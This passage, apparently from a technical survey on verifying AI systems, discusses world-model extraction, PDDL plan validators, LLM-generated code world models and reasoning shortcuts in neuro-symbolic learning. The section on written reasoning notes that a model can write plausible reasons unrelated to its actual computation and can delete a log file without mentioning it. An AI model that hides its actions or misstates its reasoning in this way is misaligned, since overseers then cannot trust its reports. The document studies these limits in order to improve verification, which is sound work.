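*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. For these agents, the failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin for its first turn and then does its best achieves at least half of the best possible success on every either-or goal, but its choices reveal nothing about the door.

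The error bound is also weaker. For a perfect agent and 50 attempts, it is about 0.11 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.001, it is about 0.035, which is 35 times p.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. The original theorem assumes that the agent can handle goals such as "at most 25 successes in 50 attempts", which covers hundreds of trillions of possible sequences. For agents that do not act at random, he shows that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as one success or 50 failures in a row. An agent that chooses the success shows that the probability of success, p, is at least (1 − p)⁵⁰.

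He also extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states and have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. The agent needs to know p only for its first choice, and it may achieve a goal without being able to tell.

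This makes the extension less useful than it sounds. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world at all, and that the result might also fail if the agent had to act quickly.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, defines the goals in terms of observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a given series of actions. Nayebi also replaces the limit on the shortfall at each goal with a limit on the average shortfall, so the agent may fail badly at some goals. In a fully observed environment, this yields a bound on the error averaged over all transitions, but the error in a single dangerous transition can still be large.

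Under partial observation, yes-or-no bets reveal very little about risk, because a perfect agent bets against an accident whether the accident's probability is 0.001 or 0.4. Nayebi proves that such bets cannot, in general, identify the probabilities. He proposes *threshold bets*, in which the agent chooses between betting on an event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent prefers the event to a 30 per cent lottery but not to a 40 per cent one, the event's probability lies between those values.

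With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average shortfall of δ, the average squared error is at most

> 2δ + 1/(4K²).

For a perfect agent and ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent has an average shortfall of even 0.0001, the typical error can reach 0.014 however many lotteries are used. Both errors are many times larger than the probability of a hazard that has a 0.001 chance of occurring.

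Nayebi also shows that good performance requires memory. Suppose a robot at the entrance to an aisle that looks empty has to bet on whether the aisle is blocked. If it saw a forklift turn in earlier, the chance that the aisle is blocked is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.1. A robot that did not store the earlier observation has to make the same bet in both cases. In one of them, its chance of winning is 0.1 when the other bet would have given it 0.9, a shortfall of 89 per cent. If both cases are equally common, the average shortfall is 44 per cent, so a robot with a much smaller shortfall must have stored, in some form, whether it saw the forklift.

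The theorem does not specify that form. Nayebi proves that if two agents meet the same demands and store nothing extra, each one's memory can be translated into the other's, but notes that the translation can be arbitrarily complex. An engineer may therefore know that the network's memory represents the forklift without being able to find the representation.

### Could a verifier use the extracted model?

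Richens and colleagues suggest that their result could help AI safety proposals that need an accurate model of the world. People may be unable to write such a model for a complex environment, but a capable agent would already contain one, and the model would be more accurate in more capable agents.

This argument has a gap. The error bound depends on the failure rate δ, which compares the agent with the best possible agent. Calculating the best possible agent's success rate generally requires the true transition probabilities, which the engineer is trying to find. She could measure her own agent's success by letting it push the door 50 times, but then she could estimate the probability directly by counting how often it gets through.

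The procedure also needs a list of states before it starts, and nobody has one for a street seen through a camera. Even with a list, the number of probabilities to estimate grows quickly. For one crossing with six states and two actions, the engineer would estimate 72. Ten crossings have about 60 million states, which makes more than 10¹⁵ pairs of states for each action.

Richens and colleagues also point out that the theorem shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it. A proof about the agent's behaviour would still have to cover those choices.

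### Proofs that use the network's mechanism

Knowledge of a network's insides can also help in a more modest way, by shortening a proof about the network itself. Suppose a network has 40 units arranged in 20 pairs, and each pair computes

> ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z).

The difference max(0, z) − max(0, −z) always equals z. If z is positive, the first term is z and the second is 0. If z is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is −z, so the difference is again z. A verifier that splits on active and inactive units may face about a million combinations. An engineer who has noticed the pattern can prove once that each pair of units passes z on unchanged. The verifier then has no cases to split, and the rest of the proof concerns a linear formula.

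Training rarely produces such exact patterns. Suppose the second term in each pair is ReLU(−1.01z), with z between −1 and 1. Each pair then returns a value between z − 0.01 and z. If the network adds up the 20 pairs, the simple description is off by at most 0.2. The short proof still works if the requirement leaves a margin of 0.5. If the margin is only 0.1, the engineer needs a more exact description or must return to splitting cases.

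This use of a mechanism is safer than relying on a probe. The proof bounds the difference between the description and the actual weights for every allowed input, so it remains sound even if the description is poor. A probe's accuracy on test positions gives no such guarantee. However, the pattern is hard to find because the units in a large trained network are not already sorted into pairs.

### Written reasoning as evidence

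Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language, before they answer or act. This text seems easier to interpret than the activations because it uses words such as "pedestrian" with their usual meanings. A person or a program can read it and look for signs of trouble.

However, the text is part of the network's output, not a transcript of its computation. The network can omit parts of its computation and write plausible reasons that played no part in the result. Training that rewards only correct answers does little to make the text complete.

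A chain of thought is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If an agent writes that it intends to delete a log file, an engineer has good reason to stop it, but an agent may also delete the file without mentioning it.

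## World models written in symbols, and checking plans against them

Engineers who write a world model in symbols give every element a meaning at the start, so they don't have to work out afterwards what it stands for, as they would with the numbers in a model extracted from a network. Researchers in automated planning have worked this way since about 1970, using models simple enough for a short program to check a robot's plan against them.

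### An action model for a robot

An action model describes a world through objects, facts and actions. A fact is a statement about objects, such as "the cup is in the kitchen", and a state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced this format in 1971 with STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues published a standard language for such models, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

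Suppose a household robot has to take a cup from the kitchen to the hall. It has three actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup in room r | Robot in r, cup in r, hand empty | Holding cup | Cup in r, hand empty |
| Drive from r to s | Robot in r, floor of s dry | Robot in s | Robot in r |
| Put down the cup in r | Robot in r, holding cup | Cup in r, hand empty | Holding cup |

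In PDDL, the second row looks like this:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?r ?s - room)
  :precondition (and (robot-in ?r) (floor-dry ?s))
  :effect (and (robot-in ?s) (not (robot-in ?r))))
```

The question marks indicate variables, so one definition covers every pair of rooms. The action definitions go into a domain file. A separate problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

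### Checking a plan fact by fact

A validator is a program that checks whether a plan works according to the model. The one in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) compares each action's preconditions with the current state, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. Planning researchers often use VAL, a validator that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004.

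At the start, the robot and the cup are in the kitchen, the robot's hand is empty and both floors are dry. The goal is "cup in hall". The validator works through a three-step plan as follows:

| Step | Preconditions found in the state | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup in the kitchen | Robot in kitchen, cup in kitchen, hand empty | Robot in kitchen, holding cup, both floors dry |
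| Drive from kitchen to hall | Robot in kitchen, hall floor dry | Robot in hall, holding cup, both floors dry |
| Put down the cup in the hall | Robot in hall, holding cup | Robot in hall, cup in hall, hand empty, both floors dry |

The last state contains "cup in hall", so the plan is valid.

Now suppose someone has just mopped the hall. The starting state no longer contains "hall floor dry", and the validator treats missing facts as false. It therefore rejects the plan at the second step and reports the unmet precondition.

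If the person who wrote the model had not thought to include the condition `(floor-dry ?s)` in the definition of driving, the validator would accept the same plan even though the hall is still wet. The robot would then drive onto the wet floor with the cup in its hand and might skid.

The validator made no mistake. Whether the plan is valid in the model depends only on two files and a list of actions, so a program can check it in a fraction of a second. The validator cannot check whether the model correctly describes the real floors, wheels and cups.

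A missing precondition is also easy to overlook, because every plan that was valid before the deletion is still valid, and some that were invalid become valid. If the writer had instead left out an effect, such as "cup in r" for putting the cup down, no plan would reach the goal and someone would notice.

### What stays the same, what follows, and what nobody listed

The table above assumes that an action leaves unchanged any fact its definition does not mention. After the robot picks up the cup, the hall floor is still dry, although the definition of picking up does not mention floors. In ordinary logic that conclusion does not follow from the definition, so someone has to write it down. The example has six specific actions and eight possible facts, and in 32 of the 48 combinations the action does not change the fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts there would be up to 100,000 statements,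 most of them about things that stay the same. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the *frame problem*.

STRIPS avoids it with a convention that an action changes only the facts listed among its effects. Raymond Reiter gave a version for general logic in 1991, with one statement for each fact F:

> F is true after an action exactly when the action makes F true, or F was true before and the action does not make it false.

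These answers work well, but they assume that nothing changes unless the robot acts. If a child spills water in the hall while the robot is picking up the cup, the model still represents the floor as dry at the second step.

The *ramification problem*, which J. J. Finger named in 1987, is the problem of representing an action's indirect effects. Suppose a spoon is in the cup and the starting state includes "spoon in kitchen". None of the three actions is defined to move the spoon, so at the end of the plan the spoon is still in the kitchen in the model, although the real spoon is in the hall. The usual solution is a general rule that an object is wherever its container is. A 2004 version of PDDL allows such rules, and the validator reapplies them after every action.

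The rule needs a direction, because the statement "the spoon and the cup are in the same room" would also be true if the spoon stayed in the kitchen and kept the cup there. In the mid-1990s, Fangzhen Lin and others therefore added causation to the logic, so that moving the cup moves the spoon.

The deleted precondition is an example of the *qualification problem*, which McCarthy described in the late 1970s. One of his examples is crossing a river in a rowing boat, where the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and anyone can keep adding conditions. Restoring "the floor is dry" to the robot's model would still leave out loose rugs, trailing cables and flat batteries.

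McCarthy's answer, published in 1980, was to assume that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. The robot may drive to the hall if nothing abnormal prevents it, and a report of a wet floor cancels that conclusion. This suits a planner, which has to act on incomplete knowledge, but it is a poor basis for a safety proof because any hazard nobody has reported counts as absent.

### Writing common knowledge by hand

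The largest attempt to write down what such models leave out is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His staff entered everyday knowledge in a logical language, for example that a person cannot be in two places at once. By outside estimates, the project produced about 30 million statements, took around 2,000 person-years, and cost around 200 million dollars, or about seven dollars per statement.

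Cyc found some practical uses, such as answering researchers' questions about heart surgery records at the Cleveland Clinic. But it did not reach Lenat's larger aim, a system with enough common sense to learn the rest by reading. Its builders also could not keep all its statements consistent, so they divided them into contexts, each with its own assumptions. A robotics engineer using Cyc would have to choose the right context, and would still not know which preconditions nobody had entered.

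### Action models written by a language model

Language models learn from text in which people have already described floors, cups and spoons, so getting this knowledge from them takes much less work. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write PDDL. The prompt described the robot and one action in English and gave examples from another domain. GPT-4 then wrote the action's preconditions and effects and named any new kinds of fact it needed. The researchers went through all the actions twice, because a fact introduced for a later action, such as that furniture can be closed (from "open a piece of furniture"), can reveal a missing precondition in an earlier one.

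Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked every correction that the models needed:

| Domain | Actions | Parameters and conditions | Errors by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household robot | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Changing a tyre | 13 | 108 | 4 |
| Parcel logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |

Three of the 59 errors were PDDL syntax errors. The other 56 concerned the content, mostly missing or wrong preconditions and effects. In the action for picking up an object, GPT-4 left out the condition that nothing else is stacked on top, although the list of facts in its prompt included one for stacking. In another action, it wrote that mashed food both was and was not in its container.

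GPT-4 corrected all 56 content errors after the researchers sent 59 messages explaining them in English. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, then found valid plans for all 21 logistics tasks and 95 per cent of the 27 household tasks. The few failures came from errors in translating the user's request into a PDDL goal.

The planning results show that the corrected models were usable, but the evidence that they were accurate comes from the students' inspection. The models would still omit any hazard that no student thought of. The researchers also supplied the facts of each starting state, so a robot would need a way to perceive, for example, whether a floor is dry.

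Later work makes this distinction part of the method. *PDDLCoder* (2026) uses different tools for models with syntax errors, models that have no solution, and models whose plans conflict with the real task. A parser finds syntax errors and a planner shows when a model has no solution, but finding a conflict with the task requires information from outside the model. PDDLCoder's evaluation therefore runs each final plan in a hidden simulation of the task. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) has language models write only the problem file and assumes a correct domain file, which it calls harder to generate. It also acknowledges that its planner and validator check only whether a plan can be executed.

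### Letting a language model propose plans

A language model can also write the plan itself, with a validator to check it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop in which the language model proposes a plan and programs called critics examine it. If a critic finds a fault, the system reports it to the language model, which tries again. The system returns a plan only after every critic that checks correctness has accepted it.

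If those critics are sound, the loop is sound too, however bad the proposals are. The loop is complete only if the language model eventually proposes a correct plan for every problem that has one, which nobody can guarantee.

On average, about 12 per cent of GPT-4's unaided plans worked. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, the success rate rose to 82 per cent in Blocks World, where a robot arm stacks blocks, and 70 per cent in a logistics domain. Letting the language model criticise its own answers did not help. In a related test on colouring graphs, it made the results worse, because the model rejected correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

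These figures come from models that are now several generations old, so they only weakly support the general claim in the paper's title. The argument for an external critic does not depend on them, because even a language model whose plans were right 99 per cent of the time would need a separate check to catch the remaining 1 per cent.

Success was only about 10 per cent in Mystery Blocks World, which is the same puzzle with misleading names for the objects and actions. The names make no difference to a validator such as VAL, which only compares strings, for example to check whether `floor-dry` appears in the state. But a language model relies on what the words usually mean, so *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) leaves out a domain with misleading names.

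For problems that fit into PDDL, a conventional planner is usually the better choice. Guan and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same tasks, with up to eight rounds of feedback for the language model:

| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 with VAL's feedback | 48% | 33% |
| Fast Downward | 95% | 100% |

Kambhampati and colleagues agree that conventional planners can be far more efficient where they apply. They see the loop as useful for requests that are hard to express in PDDL, such as a holiday that stays within a budget and includes varied attractions. On a travel-planning benchmark where GPT-3.5 Turbo had succeeded 0.7 per cent of the time, ten rounds of criticism raised success rates about sixfold. Language models also wrote some of the critics for this test, so the guarantee holds only if those critics are correct, and they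 need checking too.

### World models as program code

PDDL suits worlds with a limited number of clear-cut facts. Ordinary program code can also describe velocities, card decks and scoring rules. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) presents an agent that writes a Python program to explain its observations so far and uses it to plan. Where the evidence allows, the program must make optimistic predictions about the agent's reward, which gives the agent a reason to explore. In simple grid worlds and planning tasks, the agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning did, and it adapted to new environments by editing its code.

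Finding one large program that explains everything becomes difficult in richer worlds. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, combine many small programs instead. Each program i assigns probabilities pᵢ to possible values of the next observation o, and has a weight θᵢ that the system fits to the data:

> p(o) is proportional to p₁(o)^θ₁ × p₂(o)^θ₂ × …

Suppose one program predicts that a player who presses "left" will move left, with probability 0.9, and another predicts that a player touching a wall will stay still, also with probability 0.9. If both conditions hold and the programs have weights 1 and 2 respectively, "moves left" scores 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009 and "stays still" scores 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. The combined model therefore gives a 90 per cent chance that the player stays still. A program whose condition does not hold gives every outcome the same probability, so it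 does not affect the result.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the approach on two Atari games. Their agent learned from demonstrations of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. In Montezuma's Revenge, it collected the first key, which neither WorldCoder nor a reinforcement-learning agent with 20 million steps of practice managed, and it also collected the key in a rearranged version of the game. In Pong, it lost by an average of 12 points in games played to 21, while the reinforcement-learning agent, after far longer practice, won by 17.

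The programs predict the movements of objects, not pixels, and the researchers had to adjust the object detector by hand for each game. The method also adds noise so that every outcome has a probability above zero. This helps the model keep working when something unexpected happens, but makes it hard to prove that an event never happens. The researchers add some hard constraints, for example to stop a player from sinking into the ground.

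*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) applied the idea to ten board, card and bargaining games, four of them newly invented. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules in English and records of five games played with random moves. Gemini wrote a program with functions for the legal moves, the next state and the scores. The system turned the recorded moves into tests and sent Gemini error reports until the program passed every test or the budget ran out. The researchers then tested the programs on 10,000 moves from 100 new games, some with skilled players.

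The programs for the five games without hidden information were highly accurate. For games with hidden information, the results were mixed, even though the recorded games revealed the hidden cards:

| Game | Correct on the recorded games | Correct on new games |
|---|---|---|
| Quadranto (new) | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of war (new) | 100% | 98.1% |
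| Gin rummy | 78.2% | 74.6% |

The language model did not correctly reproduce gin rummy's multi-stage scoring procedure, even after 500 attempts. (The paper's text gives slightly higher figures for gin rummy, 84 and 79 per cent.) The programs for Bargaining and Hand of war are more worrying for verification, because they passed every test but were still wrong about nearly one move in 50.

A search algorithm that planned with these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games when Gemini chose moves directly. However, an agent can win with an inaccurate model. The program for gin rummy was wrong about a quarter of the time, but its agent still did well because its opponent often forfeited by failing to make a legal move.

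### A program that passes every test

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) investigated how a wrong program can pass tests. The experiment used a small chess-like game with an added rule that if nobody has won after 100 turns, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decides only 2.5 per cent of games between players who move at random, but about half of the games between competent players. Aguilar Martín left the rule out of the description, asked GPT-5.4 mini to write the game as a program, and tested the result on about 40 random games.

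If a rule matters in a share r of random games, the chance that N independent games all miss it is

> (1 − r)ᴺ.

For r = 0.025 and N = 40, this is about 36 per cent. In the experiment, the rule was absent from the test games in ten of 20 runs, and nine of those ten programs passed. No program passed when the rule appeared. The nine accepted programs agreed with every recorded move, but agents that planned with them scored 34.5 per cent against an opponent that used the true rules, compared with about 50 per cent for an even match.

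Giving the language model more examples did not repair the programs. In these tests, it translated rules given in words but did not infer the missing rule from recorded games. With the complete description, all 20 programs passed and played almost evenly. The study is a preprint covering one family of language models, and its author constructed the rule to be rare in random play, so the results do not show how often such gaps occur in practice.

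The same formula applies to hazards. If an accident happens in one run out of 10,000 on average, a test of 10,000 random runs has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. A planner may also choose plans that lead to situations the tests missed, as the delivery robot did with its shortcut.

It helps to test a program in the situations where a planner will use it. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, 2,000 random playthroughs revealed no errors in a faulty program, but replacing one of them with a playthrough by a trusted planner revealed four. If a world is small enough, a test can cover all of it. A generated program for noughts and crosses agreed with the true rules in all 5,478 reachable positions, apart from a difference in finished games that no planner would encounter.

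Both of these checks compare the generated program with a correct one, which exists for board games. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) describes code models for physical tasks, again with a simulator as the reference. Plans made with these models succeeded 69.0 per cent of the time on average, 23.5 percentage points more than with the best earlier code models. For navigation and grasping, the plans worked nearly as well as those made in the simulator itself, but they were less reliable for pushing objects. Trying a shortlist of plans in the simulator closed most of that gap. A kitchen has no such reference program, so a robot there would have to try the shortlisted plans on real cups.

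### Readable models and their gaps

Engineers can read, edit and rerun a model written as code. If they discover that a robot skids on wet floors, they can add one precondition, and every later check will include it. Making the same change to a neural network would take new training data and new tests. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), WorldCoder needs no language-model calls once its program exists, so predictions take little compute.

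*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, adds that code gives exactly reproducible results and makes formal verification possible. Little formal verification has been done so far. The large code models above were tested on samples, except for noughts and crosses, which was checked exhaustively. A Python program can have unlimited states and loops that never end, and no verifier can decide every property of every such program. A proof about all runs usually needs a more restricted language or a limit on the states.

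Code also covers only what its writer or the data included. A rule-based program without a rule for wet floors gives skidding zero probability, while a neural network with the same gap in its data may still give it some. The bound on model error from the discussion of closed loops applies to code as well, and readable rules do not make the error ε smaller.

Errors in a world model's code can also spread to other systems. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes training language models on many generated worlds, and warns that the models learn the right rules from a world only if its dynamics are correct. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) states a similar assumption for planning. A search algorithm can use any program that runs, but how well it plays depends on whether the program represents the game correctly.

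Zheng and colleagues recommend treating language models as assistants whose output needs independent checks. The checks on a generated specification include whether its syntax is valid, whether its conditions can all be true together, whether each condition traces back to a system requirement, and whether the specification agrees with the system's observed behaviour. Only the last check compares the specification with events in the world.

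Delgrange proposes that a language model write world models in PRISM, a restricted language for which automatic probabilistic verifiers exist. For example, if a delivery robot found a corridor blocked, the language model would revise the specification and the program, and the verifier would return any counterexamples for another revision. These revisions can remove contradictions between the program and the specification, but a program that omits part of the robot's environment, such as forklifts, may still pass on the first attempt.

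## Connecting symbols to what the sensors show

A plan validator cannot check whether the hall floor is dry, and a rule about pedestrians has the same weakness. The rule "Stop for pedestrians" protects people only if the car's symbol "pedestrian" is true when a person is in the road. In practice, a neural network has to set that symbol from camera images.

### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a program could mean anything to the program, and not only to the people who read them. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists of more Chinese symbols, so the learner never gets from the symbols to the things they stand for.

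Harnad proposed connecting a set of basic symbols to perception. A system would learn from its senses which features distinguish horses and which distinguish stripes. It could then recognise a zebra from the description "striped horse" without having seen one. He suggested using neural networks to learn the features.

Brooks avoided the problem by building robots without such symbols. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi argued in 2005 that a real solution must not take any meanings from the designers, and that none of the proposals they reviewed met this condition. Luc Steels claimed in 2008 that researchers had solved the problem, pointing to robots that developed shared words for what they saw through their cameras.

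Verification needs less than Taddeo and Floridi demand. If a network learns from photographs that people have labelled "pedestrian", the meaning comes from those people, and an engineer has no objection to that. Words that robots invent for themselves would not help her, because her requirement uses a human word. She needs the symbol to be true when people would agree that a pedestrian is there. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) use "symbol grounding" in this practical sense in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

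### Building rules into learning

Many systems that combine networks with rules work in two stages. First, a network estimates which *concepts*, such as a red light or a pedestrian, are present in an image. Rules then derive a *label*, such as "stop" or "go", from those concepts. Marking every concept in every image is expensive, so developers usually train the system on images that carry only the correct label, and the network has to learn the concepts indirectly.

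The *semantic loss*, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a penalty for breaking the rules during training. For an image x with the correct label y, it is

> −log Σ P(c | x), summed over every combination of concepts c that the rules allow together with y.

Suppose the rule is "stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian", and the correct label is "stop". The network gives a red light a probability of 0.3 and a pedestrian 0.2, and treats them as independent:

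| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Allowed with "stop"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.06 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.24 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.14 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.56 | No |

The allowed combinations add up to 0.44, so the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. Training can reduce it by raising either probability. If the probability of a red light rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.08, whether or not the image contains a red light.

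Developers add this penalty to the ordinary training loss. After training, the network outputs labels directly, without applying the rules, so it can report a pedestrian and still output "go". This could happen on a new image even if the semantic loss were zero on every training image.

DeepProbLog, a programming language that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018, keeps the rules in use after training. It calculates the probability of each label as

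> P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x), summed over all combinations of concepts c.

In the example, P(y | c) is 1 if the rule gives label y for combination c, and 0 otherwise. "Stop" therefore has a probability of 0.44 and "go" 0.56. If the network is certain that there is a pedestrian, "go" has a probability of zero. The drawback is the amount of computation, since 21 yes-or-no concepts have 2,097,152 combinations. DeepProbLog compiles the rules into a more compact form that avoids repeating calculations, but in the worst case the computation still grows exponentially.

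A constraint layer is a final layer that removes forbidden outputs. Suppose a network gives the forbidden output "stop and move forward" a probability of 0.3, "stop" alone 0.4, "move forward" alone 0.2 and neither 0.1. The layer sets the first to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.7, which gives 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The result satisfies the constraint whatever the network's weights are, so the network doesn't need to be verified for this property. Chiatti and colleagues mention a similar technique that forces a language model's output to follow a given grammar.

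DeepProbLog and constraint layers guarantee that a system's outputs are consistent with the rules and with one another, but not that its concepts match the scene. For example, if the network classifies the road as empty while a child is crossing, the output "go" still complies with every rule.

### A swap that training cannot detect

Suppose a network has swapped two concepts, so that it labels red lights as pedestrians and pedestrians as red lights. An ordinary car stops for either. Developers then reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that lets the ambulance pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is present.

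| In front of the vehicle | Network's report | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Stop (correct) | Stop (should go) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (should stop) |
| Both | Both | Stop (correct) | Stop (correct) |

The ordinary car makes no mistake on any scene, so neither training nor testing on its actions can reveal the swap. The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though it applies its rules correctly. Marconato and colleagues call it a *reasoning shortcut* when, as here, a system predicts labels accurately and obeys the rules but attaches its concepts to the wrong things.

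The swap also makes the car's explanations false. If someone asks why it stopped for a pedestrian, it will give a red light as the reason.

More images of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every combination. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out how many shortcuts a task has. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the rule that turns a combination into a label. The network makes no training error if

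> β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data.

Every α that meets this condition is a shortcut, except the one that always gives the true combination. For the ordinary car, only one combination leads to "go", so the network has to output it correctly. The other three lead to "stop", and for each of them the network can output any of the three. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities, of which 26 are shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it may go, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

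Some shortcuts satisfy a rule trivially. For example, a network that never reports a pedestrian always satisfies the rule "If there is a pedestrian, stop." *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats these cases separately and warns that they are a particular problem when the rules provide most of the training signal.

### How often networks learn shortcuts

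A shortcut could exist without any network learning it, so the 2023 study also measured how often networks learn one. In one task, the system had to add two handwritten digits, with only the sum as the label. The training data included every pair of digits. Among networks that fitted the data almost perfectly, 97 per cent of those using DeepProbLog had learned a shortcut, compared with 83 per cent of those using the semantic loss and 100 per cent of those using Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. When the networks had to read each digit separately, none learned a shortcut.

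In a harder version, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, and reading the digits separately was not enough. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which fall if a network detects things that are not there or misses things that are.

| Method | Sums | Digits | Digits, with concept labels | Digits, with concept labels and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 88.0 |
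| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 98.6 |

The penalty in the last column encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often. Without remedies, the systems added well but got almost every digit wrong. Results also varied so much between methods that a remedy that works for one may not work for another.

The researchers then tested DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images with four possible actions and 21 concepts:

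| Training | Actions | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and penalty | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Action labels, concept labels and penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points but lowered the action score by three. A developer who chose between these systems by action score would pick one with a poor concept score. The concept score stayed near 60 even with labels, so shortcuts do not explain all the errors. Some labels were wrong, especially for concepts that matter for turning left.

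In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues later built a larger set of tests. They found that learning good concepts was "a far-from-solved problem", both for systems with rules and for purely neural ones.

### When a task has no shortcuts

The simplest way to exclude shortcuts is to use a task in which every label comes from exactly one combination of concepts. If the label were 2 × (red light) + (pedestrian), it would be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value would determine both concepts. But producing such labels takes as much work as labelling the concepts directly.

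Other combinations in the training data can also rule out all of a task's shortcuts. The 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues reports a theorem for DeepProbLog that if a task has no shortcuts, any network that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the right concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited, error-free data and covers only the kinds of scene that occur in training.

A 2023 result by Wang and colleagues covers learning from limited data when a system uses the same network to read each of k items. It requires that k copies of one concept never give the same label as k copies of another. Adding two digits meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. Checking whether two bits differ does not meet it, because 0 and 0 give the same answer as 1 and 1, so the network can swap the two values and still answer correctly.

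For tasks that pass, the error rate on concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on labels, where k is the number of items. With two items and one wrong label in 10,000, the bound allows a concept error rate on the order of one in 100. A low error rate on actions is therefore weaker evidence about concepts than it appears, even when the task has no shortcuts.

An engineer would like to know before training whether a task is free of shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding this is coNP-complete. A shortcut is quick to confirm once found, but no known method can always show quickly that none exists. Testing every pair of concepts for a possible swap can miss longer cycles, such as a network that reads 1 as 2, 2 as 3 and 3 as 1. The test suite by Bortolotti and colleagues includes a tool that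 estimates the number of shortcuts, but the tool assumes that the network processes separate objects separately.

### What the remedies cost

Labelling concepts is the most direct remedy. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still use a shortcut for the rest. For the 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, that is up to two million combinations. A large vision model could supply the labels with less human effort, but its mistakes would enter the training data.

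*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that needs far fewer labels. It compares each new image with a few labelled examples of each concept and chooses the concept whose examples are most similar. With one example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4 to 96 per cent on a digit task and from 25 to 94 per cent on a geometric-shape task. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster in the network's internal representation. That is plausible for handwritten digits, but pedestrians vary much more in appearance. The paper also reports improvements on BDD-OIA, although the 2025 overview lists the method as failing to remove all shortcuts there.

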